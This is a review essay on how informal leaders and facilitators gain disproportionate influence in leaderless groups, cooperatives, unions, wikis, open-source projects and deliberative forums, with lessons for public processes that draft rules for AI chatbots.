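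Better-connected members could use the procedure to silence criticism. They told people who interrupted or complained to "respect the process", and the only acceptable response was to fall silent. They also told people that everyone was a leader, which sounded generous but could be a way of declining to help. When one man suggested an educational event, an influential member encouraged him to run it himself but did not intend to share the work. Friends also formed private "affinity groups" that did not have to tell the assembly what they did.

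A member called Teddy argued for months for a public television programme and got nowhere. The idea gained support when Ricky, one of the informal leaders, adopted it with an ally. Since the idea was the same, its quality can't explain the difference. But Ricky was also more forceful, and he and his ally paid for the programme, so the effect of his standing can't be separated from the effects of his forcefulness and their money. Another member had learned to ask influential people to put her suggestions forward.

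Judged by the four questions about capture, these leaders had disproportionate influence that nobody had granted them, and Powell found no collective effort to take it away. Ordinary members were partly responsible, because they cast dozens of blocks against a proposed executive committee that could have made leaders accountable. Two rival circles formed, one in favour of keeping the camp and one against. Freeman had thought such rivalry healthy where the circles compete for formal offices, but Occupy the City had none, and the quarrel split the group.

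It is much less certain that the results would have differed. Attendance fell as the weather turned cold and the assemblies dragged on, and rent, food and supplies for the camp cost about $1,000 a month. An elected committee might have lost as many people. Powell attended a few meetings of other Occupy groups, but she says she didn't attend enough to draw meaningful comparisons.

The researcher's position in the group also affected what she could learn. She believed in the cause, made close friends and began a relationship with another member. She mostly kept quiet in meetings to avoid steering them, and each faction seemed to assume that she agreed with it. This got her into some private meetings, but one influential circle left her out of most of its own, so she had to infer part of what its members did together. All 20 interviewees were white, although the core group included several black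 members and the harshest rules fell on homeless men, some of them black. The interviews therefore leave out the people with the most reason to complain about the leaders.

### The groups that stayed more equal

The main contrary case is Leach's research on two German movements, the Autonomen and the nonviolence movement, which had developed different versions of leaderless democracy over about thirty years. Leach interviewed matched samples of activists from each and found that the Autonomen were less prone to oligarchy than the nonviolence groups.

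Groups in both movements rejected hierarchy, used consensus and knew about the usual drift towards oligarchy. They also operated in the same country and on the same side of politics. Consensus and good intentions therefore can't explain why one set of groups did better, which a study of one camp alone couldn't have shown. Leach points to differences in how the two movements divided labour, ran meetings, reached decisions and chose tactics.

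The 2013 article "Culture and the Structure of Tyrannylessness" attributes the success of the more equal groups largely to shared habits. It also argues that highly structured decision-making procedures can hasten oligarchy, which is nearly the reverse of Freeman's advice. The argument is plausible because somebody has to enforce a rule about who may speak, and that person gains power over the discussion. If everyone is used to challenging a person who takes charge, the group depends less on an enforcer.

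Occupy the City adopted a ready-made consensus procedure within weeks, although most of its members had never belonged to a group that used consensus. In nine months Powell recorded only three teach-ins on racism, sexism or similar inequalities, two of them tense. The Autonomen, by contrast, could draw on decades of practice that had outlasted individual groups. Speed may also have mattered. Members of the German groups estimated that most of their decisions took less than two hours, while Occupy the City's early assemblies lasted two to four hours in the evenings, which favoured people with no other commitments.

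Shared habits may work mainly among people who are already alike, in which case the Autonomen would be an example of Freeman's exception for small, homogeneous groups. The nonviolence groups are some evidence against this, since they were also made up of committed activists and did worse. Another possible explanation is that militancy discourages visible leadership for reasons unrelated to equality. At Occupy the City, members first called themselves leaderless partly so that the police couldn't hold one person responsible for everyone's actions. A group that expects arrests has good reason to spread authority or hide it from outsiders, though two years of observation should make hidden leaders easier to detect.

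None of these studies can show how common informal elites are. Powell notes that Occupy groups formed in about 1,000 cities within a month, and that much of the research concerned the one in New York. Researchers also tend to study groups that last long enough to be worth visiting or that fail in an interesting way. Leach chose her groups because they practised leaderless democracy, so her research provides little evidence about groups that tried it and soon gave up, or that appointed a chair.

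Her finding is also of limited use to a public input process. A developer can copy the hand signals in an afternoon, but strangers invited for a few evenings can't acquire habits built over thirty years. The developer could invite an existing group that already has those habits, but its members would probably agree with one another about much else too, and the process would still exclude the wider public.

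## Cooperatives, unions and online communities over time

Nine months after Occupy the City's opening rally, about five people still attended regularly, so nobody could see what its informal leaders would have done over a longer period. Cooperatives, unions and software projects often last longer because people depend on them for a wage or for something they use every day. They also write down more of their rules, so researchers can study which rules were associated with more equal influence.

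### Workplaces without an official hierarchy

The sociologist Joyce Rothschild-Whitt wrote the classic account of workplaces that try to do without bosses, "The Collectivist Organization" (1979). She was a participant observer in five of them in California: a free medical clinic, a legal collective, a food cooperative, a free school and an alternative newspaper. Members accepted only the authority of the group as a whole, whereas in Max Weber's model of bureaucracy people obey whoever holds an office, within limits set by written rules. Koskinen (1995), in *Karismaattinen, kollektivistinen ja kollegiaalinen organisaatio*, accordingly places these collectives among organisations not based on Weber's "rational-legal" authority.

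The collectives had few written rules and only small differences in pay. They tried to spread skilled work by rotating jobs, working in teams and teaching one another. To keep order without supervisors, they relied on personal and moral appeals and recruited people who shared their values, often friends. They had abolished official rank but kept friendship as a route to influence, which Freeman complained about.

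Rothschild-Whitt acknowledged that discussion takes time and that a face-to-face quarrel is more upsetting than a dispute that goes through a procedure. She also noted that new members bring habits of commanding or deferring from school and earlier jobs. Like Freeman, she thought that differences in ability would persist.

Her related work from the same period lists conditions under which worker control tends to survive. The group limits its size and spreads knowledge of the work widely. Its members share values, criticise one another openly, and treat the organisation as something they could close if it stopped serving its purpose. They rely on themselves and the people they serve for money, not on outside backers.

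Much of this resembles Freeman's description of groups that can do without rules, but the condition about money is new. An organisation that depends on a grant has to keep the funder happy, and the member who deals with the funder knows things the others don't. Most public input processes on AI depend on a single sponsor, so they would fail this condition from the start.

Rothschild-Whitt studied five small organisations, too few to show how much each condition matters. She was also describing an ideal type, a pure form that real groups only approach, and she did not compare these organisations with similar cooperatives that used formal rules.

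### Two cooperatives with different rulebooks

The closest thing to a direct comparison is the sociologist Joan Meyers's study of two worker cooperatives in Northern California, a natural-food supermarket and a bakery that sold its bread internationally. Both had lasted about four decades and were highly formalised, with written rules and defined positions.

The bakery and the grocery distributed authority very differently, Meyers explains in *The ABCs of “Working Democracies”*, a Tocqueville21 interview about her 2022 book *Working Democracies*. The bakery's workers elected a board of directors and met four times a year to vote on proposals from managers. The grocery's workers elected several committees and met every month to vote on a wide range of topics, while semi-autonomous work groups handled daily business. Meyers calls the grocery a "participatory bureaucracy" because it had the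 written rules of a bureaucracy but no chain of command.

Meyers (2022), in *Participatory Bureaucracy*, concludes that formal rules amplified gender bias where they supported a hierarchy of managers and reduced it where they spread authority out. According to Co-op News' *Working Democracies*, a review of the book, women were a small minority at the bakery, where authority also tended to divide along racial lines, while the grocery kept its workforce balanced by gender. Neither cooperative paid women less than men or workers of colour less than white workers, so an audit of wages alone would not have revealed these differences.

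These results help reconcile Freeman, who wanted more formal structure, with Leach, who found that highly structured procedures can hasten oligarchy. One firm's rulebook might let a single manager set shifts, while another's gives that power to a committee that the members can outvote a month later. Both firms would count as highly structured, but a manager's prejudice would do more damage in the first. Distributed authority also has a weakness, because a work group that controls its own affairs may prefer people like its current members.

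Meyers also argues that the grocery's arrangement produced more equal outcomes than an informal, flat collective would. She has less evidence for this, because neither firm was informal and flat when she studied it. But she reports that white workers found it easier to enter personal networks and take over informal structures. Co-op News quotes her warning that such structures can confer "almost limitless authority".

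The two cooperatives also differed in their official attitudes to diversity. In *Diversity Regimes in Worker Cooperatives* (2016), Meyers and Steven Vallas call the bakery's approach "utilitarian" and the grocery's "communitarian". The utilitarian approach obscured how inequality worked, while the communitarian one encouraged people to notice it. A rule that lets any member challenge a decision is of little use if nobody sees a problem.

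Two firms are a small sample, and a bakery and a supermarket attract different applicants, which might explain some of the gap in the number of women. *Gender- and Race-Based Inequalities in Democratic Worker-Owned Firms* uses the first national survey of workers in American cooperatives to test whether findings from such case studies hold more widely. Its results suggest that cooperatives can empower women and people of colour but may still reproduce some wider inequalities, so worker ownership alone doesn't equalise influence.

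### Rotation and equal pay in a hotel

The collectives Rothschild-Whitt studied rotated jobs partly out of conviction. Katherine Sobering's *The People's Hotel* (2022) follows a much larger business that did the same. After the Bauen Hotel in Buenos Aires closed in 2001, some of its former employees occupied the building and reopened it as a cooperative. They made decisions democratically, rotated jobs and paid all members equally. Sobering volunteered there and used archives. The cooperative kept the hotel open for nearly two decades.

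Rotation and equal pay support each other. When every job pays the same, nobody loses income by giving up a desirable post, so people have less reason to hold on to it. Someone who has cleaned rooms and worked at reception knows enough about both jobs to question a colleague who says something can't be done. Rotation therefore weakens the dependence on experts that Michels considered the main source of leaders' power.

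But the hotel is a favourable case for rotation, because a newcomer can learn many of its jobs fairly quickly, although keeping accounts or arguing with lawyers takes longer to learn. The hotel's members had also occupied the building together and faced the threat of eviction for years, which may have encouraged solidarity regardless of the rules. There is no similar hotel without rotation and equal pay to compare it with. *Gender In/equality in Worker-Owned Businesses* (2014), a review Sobering co-wrote, covers employee share-ownership plans, cooperatives and communes. It concludes that women benefit from working in such organisations but that disparities between men and women remain.

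For a group drafting rules for a chatbot, equal pay would mean paying every participant the same hourly rate, including for drafting between meetings. The policy officer who wrote a weekend draft about teenagers would then have lost one advantage over the school nurse. She would still have had more practice at writing policy, which the nurse could gain only by taking a turn at drafting, with some help.

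### A union with an opposition

The hotel tried to stop anyone from keeping a position of power. The International Typographical Union, which organised North American printers, let leaders build up power but gave their opponents a way to take it from them. The union had two lasting parties that competed for national office, and incumbents regularly lost. Seymour Martin Lipset had noticed the union because it seemed to contradict Michels, and he, Martin Trow and James Coleman interviewed more than 400 of its members for *Union Democracy* (1956).

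Most unions held elections, yet most had leaders who stayed as long as they liked. A lone critic in such a union faced officials who controlled the newspaper, the staff and the membership list. In the printers' union, the party out of office had its own network of supporters and a good reason to publicise any misconduct by the union's leaders.

The three sociologists traced this to the union's history. Local unions that already valued their independence had founded it, so early on there was no central leadership to crush opposition. Printers had similar backgrounds, and many spent their free time together in clubs that the union's officials didn't run, where they could discuss union politics. A defeated president could go back to the print shop without losing much income or status, which made defeat easier to accept than it would be for a union leader who had to return to a coal mine.

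The printers' union shows that oligarchy is not inevitable, but it does not show that oligarchy is unusual. Lipset and his colleagues chose the union because it was exceptional. They agreed with Michels that every organisation has oligarchical tendencies, and they were almost as pessimistic as he was about other unions, few of which had a history like the printers'.

The case still suggests that an opposition needs its own channel to the members. The organiser of a public input process usually has the only complete list of participants' addresses. If the eight volunteers who wanted to protect teenagers' privacy had been able to write to one another after the meeting, they might have discovered that they were a majority.

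### What 683 wikis did as they grew

Lipset's team had to ask printers about their union, but a wiki, a website that its users write and edit together, stores every change. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill used such records to test whether volunteer communities become more oligarchic as they grow. Their wikis came from Wikia, a company co-founded by Jimmy Wales of Wikipedia, and covered subjects from video games to the city of Seattle.

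Shaw and Hill ranked 76,473 wikis by number of contributors and took the top 1%. After they dropped those with corrupted records, 683 remained, with 33 million edits up to April 2010. The median wiki in the sample had 218 editors and seven administrators. Administrators could delete pages, lock them and block users. The software set no limit on their number, so a growing wiki could easily have appointed more.

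They tested three predictions week by week, allowing for a wiki's age and how busy it was:

- Bigger wikis would be less likely to appoint new administrators. They were. The odds fell by about 14% each time the number of registered contributors doubled.
- Administrators would make more of the edits to the pages where a wiki discusses its policies. They did, but a doubling of contributors went with only about 2% more such edits.
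- Administrators would more often undo the work of experienced contributors, meaning people with at least five surviving edits and no more than a quarter of their edits undone. This also rose, by about 3% for each doubling.

For the last two effects, the article's text reports increases of 3% and 5% for every 1% growth in accounts, but the coefficients in its results are roughly a hundred times smaller. Shaw and Hill say that the effects come to fractions of an edit per week and are nearly flat over much of the range. The finding about appointments is the strongest of the three. Seattle's wiki, for example, kept gaining users but appointed no administrator between late 2005 and 2010.

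The prediction about undone edits was meant to capture how leaders' interests drift from members' interests, which is the hardest thing to measure. An administrator who removes an experienced user's paragraph may be imposing her own taste, or she may be keeping a finished page tidy, and larger wikis probably have more finished pages.

Administrators hold an official position, so Shaw and Hill mostly observed formal power that had stopped changing hands. This matters for anyone who hopes to fix hidden influence by giving influential people titles, because a title makes an administrator visible but doesn't make her removable unless somebody also sets a term or a recall procedure. The study can't show whether such rules would have helped, because it compared wikis by size, not by how they chose or dismissed administrators.

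The sociologist Konieczny reached a more hopeful conclusion about Wikipedia in 2009, finding many factors that prevent or slow oligarchy there. Part of the reason may be that Wikipedia has far more elaborate written policies than most fan sites. But it is also far larger and better known, so a single comparison with it can't isolate the effect of its policies. Shaw and Hill note that a few of the wikis they studied also looked robustly democratic, and they leave the explanation to later research.

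### A constitution to restrain a leader

Debian, a volunteer software project, wrote rules to restrain its leader. Its volunteers have maintained a free operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, since 1993. *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (O'Mahony and Ferraro, 2007) traces the project's first 13 years through interviews, election debates and more than 17,000 messages.

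Debian's founder handed the leadership to a trusted lieutenant in 1996 without a vote. The new leader began to call himself president and started several projects to manage Debian's growth. Members objected, and he proposed an elected board, partly so that he would no longer be the only person with real authority. They then persuaded him to withdraw from the election. His successor promised to be less directive and led the drafting of a constitution, which 357 developers ratified using its own voting procedure.

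The constitution created an elected leader with a one-year term and limited the job in four ways:

- The leader must make decisions that are consistent with the consensus of the developers.
- The leader has no more say over what goes into the software than any other developer.
- Developers can vote to overturn the leader's decisions or to remove the leader altogether.
- A separate technical committee settles technical disputes, and it needs a three-quarters majority to overrule a developer.

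Nine people led Debian in those 13 years. In 2006, developers who disliked how the leader was managing the project's boundaries tried to remove him through the formal procedure. They lost the vote, and the dispute stayed within the rules. Ten years earlier, removing a leader had taken private persuasion. Election turnout gradually fell from 51–60% to 43%, which is respectable for volunteers on several continents.

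The developers never elected a candidate who promised a hands-off approach. From 2003 they elected people who promised to motivate and coordinate others, and these leaders claimed more authority than the constitution's drafters seem to have intended. The developers could let a leader do more because they knew how to remove one.

Personal contact still mattered for who was on Debian's leadership team. O'Mahony and Ferraro could measure it because Debian developers verify one another's identity in person and then sign each other's digital keys, leaving a dated record of who has met whom. They analysed 815 developers in 2003. Members of the leadership team had met 43 others on average, while a typical developer had met fewer than ten. With other factors held constant, each additional person a developer had met was associated with about 6% higher odds of being on the team. Long service and maintaining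 widely used software also helped, but maintaining more pieces of software did not.

Some of the causation may run the other way, since people in prominent posts travel more and meet more colleagues. Most of the team also hadn't stood for election. The constitution gave members strong control over one post, but others were filled by appointment. The leader chose the technical committee, and the people who managed releases and decided who received a developer account served indefinitely.

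### Rules that protected insiders

Debian's constitution listed members' rights without explaining how anyone became a member. By 1999 the project had a long queue of applicants, and existing developers complained that newcomers were adding faulty software faster than anyone could fix it. They also feared that a malicious volunteer would plant a virus. In October the elected leader closed the project to new members while a committee designed an admission process. He chose the committee from developers who wrote to him privately. The first newcomer joined the following April.

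Applicants now had to meet a developer in person, pass tests of skill and philosophy, and obtain a recommendation. In 2001 the head of the committee proposed that nobody should apply without the backing of an existing developer, and the project agreed. The change saved the committee time but shut out anyone who didn't already know a developer. Freeman had objected to the same kind of exclusion in groups with no rules.

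*Managing the Boundaries of an 'Open' Project* (Ferraro and O'Mahony, 2012) examined who sat on this committee. In 2001, developers who had met five more colleagues had 76% higher odds of being a member, while those who maintained one more piece of software had about 3% higher odds. New applicants then tended to connect with people who were already well connected, so the process strengthened the position of those who ran it. The committee's head won the next election for project leader.

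The founders were not the ones who benefited, however. Long-standing developers were less likely to join the committee, apparently because they preferred programming to administration. The project also stayed open to newcomers, and 934 people had passed through the process by January 2009. The threat to the software was real, and open entry had begun to damage it, so it would be unfair to call the process a plot. But the people who wrote the entry rules were already central to the project, and the rules made them more central.

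Rules can also apply more often to ordinary members than to those in charge. The Apache Software Foundation supports more than 350 volunteer projects and describes itself as resisting hierarchy. In *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities*, Chakraborti, Zhong and colleagues (2022) analysed 328 of its policy statements. More of the statements applied to participants than to people in authority, though "must" and "may" appeared in similar proportions for both groups. They interpreted this similarity as a sign of egalitarian values, but it is weak evidence of equal power, because a rule that a mentor must approve a release also gives the mentor a veto.

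### Founders and the people who run the server

Debian and Apache are unusual in having written so much down. Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, note that a project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, starts with one founding contributor in control, and that most projects stay that way. They compared the first and latest governance documents of 637 projects that had them. Over time the documents defined more roles and actions, and covered them more evenly. The researchers analysed only the texts, so the study doesn't show whether anyone followed them.

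The media scholar Nathan Schneider uses the term "implicit feudalism" for the highly centralised and barely accountable rule that people usually put up with in online communities, from large platforms to small group chats. In *Constitutional agents for online governance* (2026), he blames much of this on the technology. Running a server takes expertise, so the people who can do it, and those who employ them, have gained a great deal of power. They then built software with rigid ranks of permission, which lets administrators remove members but gives members no way to remove administrators.

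Schneider belongs to Social.coop, a social media server that its users own as a cooperative. Its members make decisions democratically, and the volunteers on its technical team are supposed to carry them out, but sometimes they don't, or they take a long time. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The members have formal authority over the team, but only the team can change the server, and volunteers on small stipends are hard to replace.

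For years Schneider's preferred answer was software that automatically enforces a community's decisions. For example, a group chat could add a module that removes its administrator's powers when enough members vote to do so, without needing a technician to carry out the decision. He still sees merit in this, but few communities have adopted it. People find ways to exploit clear rules, and complicated software again gives an advantage to those who understand it.

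Schneider now suggests, with some reluctance, that each community could write a constitution in ordinary language and give an AI agent the administrator's powers to carry it out. Members could keep the power to override the agent by vote. The community would then depend on the company that trains the model instead of on a technician's goodwill, and a platform could impose its own constitution above the community's, as Schneider acknowledges. The proposal is a thought experiment so far.

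The public depends on AI developers much as Social.coop's members depend on its technical team. Participants can vote on a sentence, but only the developer's staff can train a model on it. Unlike those participants, the cooperative's members own the server and can see for themselves whether the team has done what they asked.

### Did the rules come first?

In nearly all these cases, members were already fairly equal when they wrote the rules associated with equality. Perhaps equal groups tend to like such rules, and the rules themselves have little effect. The printers had independent local unions before they had two parties. Debian's developers forced out a leader before they had a constitution, and they could do so because they were volunteers. That leader recalled that he had to lead where people would follow, or "they would just walk off". The constitution may mainly have recorded a power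 the developers already had.

Meyers's comparison is open to the same objection. The bakery's workers thought of themselves mainly as working class, while the grocery's workers saw themselves as workers who also differed by race, gender and in other ways. People who are alert to those differences will probably be more reluctant to hand authority to a few managers. Meyers treats the distribution of authority as a cause of the different outcomes. But in the Tocqueville21 interview she also says that identities shaped each firm's decisions about pay, scheduling and managers, and that practices at work shaped those identities. If so, a public body that copied the grocery's committees without its culture would get only part of the benefit.

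The history of the two firms is some evidence that rules have an effect. Both came out of the counterculture, but after the 1980s the bakery moved towards management by managers, while the grocery moved towards shared authority. Because they began similarly, the later gap between them is less likely to be a continuation of an old one. An earlier difference is still possible, because something must have led the members to choose different reforms.

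Survivorship could also bias the evidence in the other direction. Noori and colleagues cite research which found that the most successful self-hosted gaming communities gave their administrators even more power. If hierarchy helps a community last, long-lived organisations will tend to be less equal than the many that failed, and equal groups like the printers and the grocery will seem rarer than they are among new organisations. However, players who dislike a strict administrator can easily move to another server, so she may keep a community orderly without having to answer to the players who stay.

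The clearest sign that rules have effects of their own is a Debian rule that made influence less equal. Debian's developers valued openness, and some protested when the project stopped admitting new developers in 1999. In 2000 a qualified stranger could apply, but once the sponsorship rule took effect, she first had to find a developer to vouch for her. Equality among the developers can't explain that change. The rule caused it, and the rule outlasted the emergency that had prompted it. Ferraro and O'Mahony had no data on rejected applications, and such data would not have included people who never found a sponsor.

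## Experiments on facilitators and dominant speakers

Experimenters can give similar groups different people to run them and compare the results, whereas Debian's records can't show how the project would have turned out with someone else in charge.

Experiments have measured three outcomes that are easy to confuse: who speaks, who the others think is leading, and whose view prevails. Researchers can measure the first with a stopwatch and the second with a questionnaire. Capture depends on the third, which is harder to measure because researchers have to know what participants wanted before the discussion began.

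### Leaders assigned by lot

In 2004 the government of São Tomé and Príncipe held a national forum on how the country should spend its money. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, used it to test whether discussion leaders can manipulate such meetings. For each of 56 sites, the organisers drew three or four leaders at random from a pool of public servants and members of civil society organisations. After an opening session, participants split into groups of about 15 to 20, which were randomly assigned leaders. The 148 groups all discussed the same questions, such as whether to fund local clinics or reliable hospitals, and village roads or roads between major centres.

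Some leaders ran more than one group. If leaders made no difference, groups with the same leader should have been no more alike than any others. Spada and Vreeland (2013), who later ran their own experiment, report in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* that the leader's identity accounted for over a third of the variation in the groups' answers. Chance would produce part of that share, since any few groups will differ a little from the rest, but the overall effect was statistically significant.

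A leader can influence a group without steering it towards her own opinion. For example, a group may answer differently if she explains the options patiently than if she hurries. To distinguish the two kinds of influence, the researchers also asked the leaders for their own views. Groups tended to agree with their leaders. Where the leader favoured roads between major centres, 71% of groups chose them, compared with 51% where the leader favoured village roads. The gap was about 50 percentage points on hospitals and 35 on schools.

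However, the researchers asked leaders for their own preferences roughly a week after the meetings. By then some leaders may have adopted their group's opinion, and a leader who had failed to influence anyone might have reported the group's answer as her own to look effective. Humphreys and his co-authors acknowledged the problem. Imai and Yamamoto (2010), in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*, then calculated how much misreporting would undermine the result. On hospitals, one can be sure that leaders moved groups toward their own preferences only if no more than about 14% of the recorded preferences differed from the original ones. The limit was about 25% for schools, but only 0.2% for road improvement and public transport.

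The true effect could even have been in the opposite direction. In a survey of 266 people before the forum, 19% preferred roads between major centres. If the leaders started with similar views, the calculation implies that groups moved away from their leaders' preferences on that question. Imai and Yamamoto call the assumption of similar views tenuous, and public servants may well prefer different roads from other people.

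Spada and Vreeland doubt that the leaders simply adopted their groups' opinions, because such leaders would have to be both highly influential and highly malleable. This argument is fair but not conclusive, because a leader could sway a group through her manner or the order in which she discussed the options, and still change her mind about clinics.

Two other problems would remain even if the researchers had asked in time. Leaders were assigned at random but their opinions were not, so a better-educated leader might have had unusual priorities and also been more persuasive. Every group also had a leader, so the forum can't show what groups would have decided without one. It provides strong evidence that the choice of leader affected the answers, but only weak evidence that leaders got the answers they wanted.

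### Moderators with a script

Spada and Vreeland avoided the timing problem by assigning the opinions as well as the people. In 2007, 107 students on a politics course at Yale University voted on whether to write three short papers or one short and one long, and then on whether to take a single cumulative exam or a midterm and a final. The majority's choice bound the whole class, and the students didn't know they were taking part in an experiment.

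The researchers randomly assigned the students to 24 groups of four to six, each with a graduate student as moderator. Each student confidentially recorded a preference, and the groups then discussed each question for 15 minutes. Some moderators stayed neutral. Others read out three short statements in favour of one option, one each at the beginning, middle and end of the discussion, and could otherwise only nod or shake their heads. The students then voted by secret ballot.

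In groups with a neutral moderator, 8 of 41 students favoured the long paper beforehand and 7 voted for it. Where the moderator argued for the long paper, its supporters rose from 4 of 32 to 12, a share of the vote about 20 points higher than in the neutral groups. In the exam discussion, 46 of 49 students with a neutral moderator voted for the midterm and final, compared with 20 of 27 whose moderator argued against that option. Moderators who backed the more popular option had less effect, but they had few people left to convince. The researchers had balanced the scripts, so the class as a whole chose what it would probably have chosen anyway.

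The numbers are small, so the true figure for the long paper could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 41 points. That range is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if the students were independent, although those in the same group heard the same moderator and one another's arguments.

Each script also combined an endorsement with a reason. One reason was that students who chose the long paper could use the short one as a draft. A student who changed her vote after hearing this may have been deferring to the moderator or may have found it a good point. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish the two. The difference matters to a group's sponsor because only deference is a fault in the process. But even good reasons can skew a decision if the person in charge gives them for only one side.

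Undergraduates may also defer to graduate students, though none of these moderators had ever graded anyone in their group. In other ways the experiment probably understates what moderators can do. Its moderators complained that the script left them feeling paralysed. At weekly city budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, one of the researchers had seen moderators interrupt, shout, and warn that people who criticised the city government would get no money for their projects.

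Other studies have found no such influence. In Tanzania, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of voters to discuss how the country should use its natural gas revenue. Opinions changed, but the researchers found no evidence that facilitators or fellow group members had distorted them. Spada and Vreeland also cite an experiment by Farrar and colleagues in which moderators kept their opinions to themselves. Groups with active and passive moderators ended up with much the same policy views. Together, the studies suggest that the danger comes mainly from facilitators who take sides.

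### Talking, leading and getting one's way

A participant has no script and no control over who speaks next, but may still dominate by talking. In the 1950s, Fred Strodtbeck and his colleagues at the University of Chicago studied this using mock juries drawn from real jury pools, which listened to a recorded trial and deliberated. Strodtbeck, Rita James and Charles Hawkins reported in *Social Status in Jury Deliberations* (1957) that men and people with higher-status occupations participated more. They also had more influence, and other jurors thought them more competent for the task.

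In these juries, the same kinds of people tended to speak most, look most capable and get their way, which makes it hard to tell what caused what. A business owner may have won the argument because he talked a lot, or he may have talked a lot because the others kept turning to him, as status characteristics theory would predict.

*Testing the Babble Hypothesis* (MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues, 2020) examines the "babble hypothesis" that people take whoever talks most for a leader, almost regardless of what that person says. University students worked on a task in small groups and voted on who had led. Those who spoke for longer received more votes, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence, personality and gender, and for the possibility that being treated as a leader makes a person talk more. Men received about one more vote than women on average, according to the World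 Economic Forum's *People who speak more are more likely to be considered leaders* (2021).

In *Speaking Time and Leadership* (2021), MacLaren writes that those who emerge as leaders speak the most but aren't necessarily the best qualified. He also told PsyPost that speaking time might be a proxy for something else, such as interruptions, posture or changes in pitch, and that researchers may not yet have a good way to measure the content of speech. If the measure of content is crude, a weak measured effect doesn't show that content is unimportant.

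More importantly, the students voted on who had led them, and a group can regard somebody as its leader and still reject his proposals.

*Signaling with babble?*, a newer paper described in LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025), repeated the test with a different group task. It suggests that the gender gap in who emerges as a leader may come partly from how listeners interpret a person's talk, not only from how much the person says. If so, a facilitator who gave everyone equal speaking time would close only part of the gap.

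Talking more is even less closely linked to winning others over. In the five Deliberative Polls that Siu analysed, people who talked more did not significantly shift others towards their views. The quality of their arguments may matter more. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, although the association varied with how a good argument was defined. People may also judge an argument to be well reasoned because they agree with it.

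### Do groups move towards the privileged?

*Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test of whose view prevails, though it examines only opinions and not speaking time. It pooled 21 Deliberative Polls from Britain, the United States, China, Bulgaria and elsewhere, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs.

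For each pair they calculated a score for what they call domination:

D = (A₂ − A₁) × R

A₁ and A₂ are the group's average opinions before and after the discussion, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is +1 if the advantaged members' average started above the group's average and −1 if it started below. Suppose a group's average starts at 0.6 and its male members' average at 0.8. If the group ends at 0.65, D is +0.05, because it has moved towards the men. If it ends at 0.55, D is −0.05. Unlike Siu's measure, this score also captures the size of the shift.

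The average shift was +0.008 for men, −0.013 for the better educated, almost zero for people with higher incomes, and −0.015 for people with all three advantages. These shifts are very small. If three members of a group of 20 each moved by a tenth of the scale, the group's average would change by 0.015. Whichever advantage the researchers considered, fewer than half of the pairs (44.7% to 48.5%) moved towards the advantaged members' opinions.

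Participants did change their opinions, by about a fifth of the scale on average. Most of the scores were close to zero, which suggests that large shifts towards the privileged in some groups weren't cancelling out large shifts away from them in others.

A score near zero also doesn't mean that the advantaged had no influence. On average, the two sides moved towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further. Some of this convergence would happen without any persuasion, because a gap between two small groups is partly due to chance and tends to shrink when they answer again. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with Sanders's picture of discussions in which the privileged routinely win.

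But the score would not detect a persuasive speaker whose opinions differed from those of other well-off members, or a clique of friends who had nothing else in common. Like Siu's measure, it measures private opinions, not the wording of a text. All 21 events used the same method, developed by James Fishkin, who co-wrote the paper.

### Why the results differ

The findings disagree partly because Spada and Vreeland tested moderators, while Luskin and colleagues tested privileged participants. If one moderator pushed her group towards higher taxes and another pushed hers towards lower ones, the domination scores could still average zero, because neither push need be related to sex, schooling or income. The 21 polls therefore can't rule out influence by facilitators. The Tanzanian study tested for it, but in only one country and on one subject.

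Among participants, the contrast with the mock juries is most likely due to the task. Jurors have to agree on a verdict, so somebody usually has to give way in front of the others. Deliberative Polls don't ask for a joint decision, and their organisers discourage people from announcing which option they prefer before the end. Luskin and colleagues attribute their own results to these features, and to random selection and random assignment to groups, which make it harder for one side's arguments to go unheard. They accept that other kinds of deliberation sometimes produce strong domination, but note that there is little systematic evidence on what each design feature contributes, the main exception being an experiment by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker on decision rules and the number of women in a group.

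Private final votes explain only some of the difference. A secret ballot protects people who still disagree but don't want to say so. It doesn't protect people whose minds a one-sided discussion has changed, and the Yale students moved towards their moderator's option even though nobody could see how they voted. A secret ballot also doesn't help if its wording is slanted. The school nurse could have voted in secret against letting the chatbot inform parents "where appropriate", but not for a better clause, because nobody had written one.

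Balanced briefing probably reduces each speaker's influence, because participants read the main arguments on both sides before anyone in the room can present them badly. In a Deliberative Poll, they also question a panel of experts. The Yale students had no panel and only 15 minutes on each question, so three statements from the moderator made up a good part of what they heard. But briefing doesn't fully explain what happens in these events, since Sandefur and colleagues attribute the changes of opinion in Tanzania to the deliberation itself and not to information alone.

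Moderation is the hardest of the three to assess, because it gives one person the power to restrain the others. Spada and Vreeland point out that laboratory groups without moderators tend to become more extreme, while groups in Deliberative Polls don't. In the 21 polls, only 45% of the pairs moved towards the nearer extreme. Spada and Vreeland suggest that professional moderators may prefer consensus because they are trained in conflict resolution, and unintentionally nudge groups away from polarised positions. Luskin and colleagues attribute the lack of polarisation to the participants' own weighing of the arguments. Both explanations fit the data, and only a comparison with unmoderated groups could distinguish between them.

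The Yale experiment required some groups to give everyone a chance to speak before anyone could speak twice. Under this rule, the less popular writing option gained about 17 points, whichever way the moderator leaned. The rule made no significant difference in the exam discussion, perhaps because so few students held the minority view. The result is promising, but it comes from a single short discussion and hardly shows that taking turns protects minorities in general.

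For AI constitutions, the reassuring evidence applies best to processes that end with private answers, such as a poll of citizens on what a chatbot should do. It applies less well to a group that has to agree on a text, which is more like a jury. In either case, organisers still need to check on the facilitator. Spada and Vreeland recommend asking moderators for their preferences before the event and assigning them to groups at random. They also suggest using several moderators with opposing views when the moderators have a large stake in the result. If organisers also keep every group's draft, they can check whether the drafts lean towards the moderators' views. The researchers in São Tomé couldn't establish this because they asked their leaders for their views a week too late.

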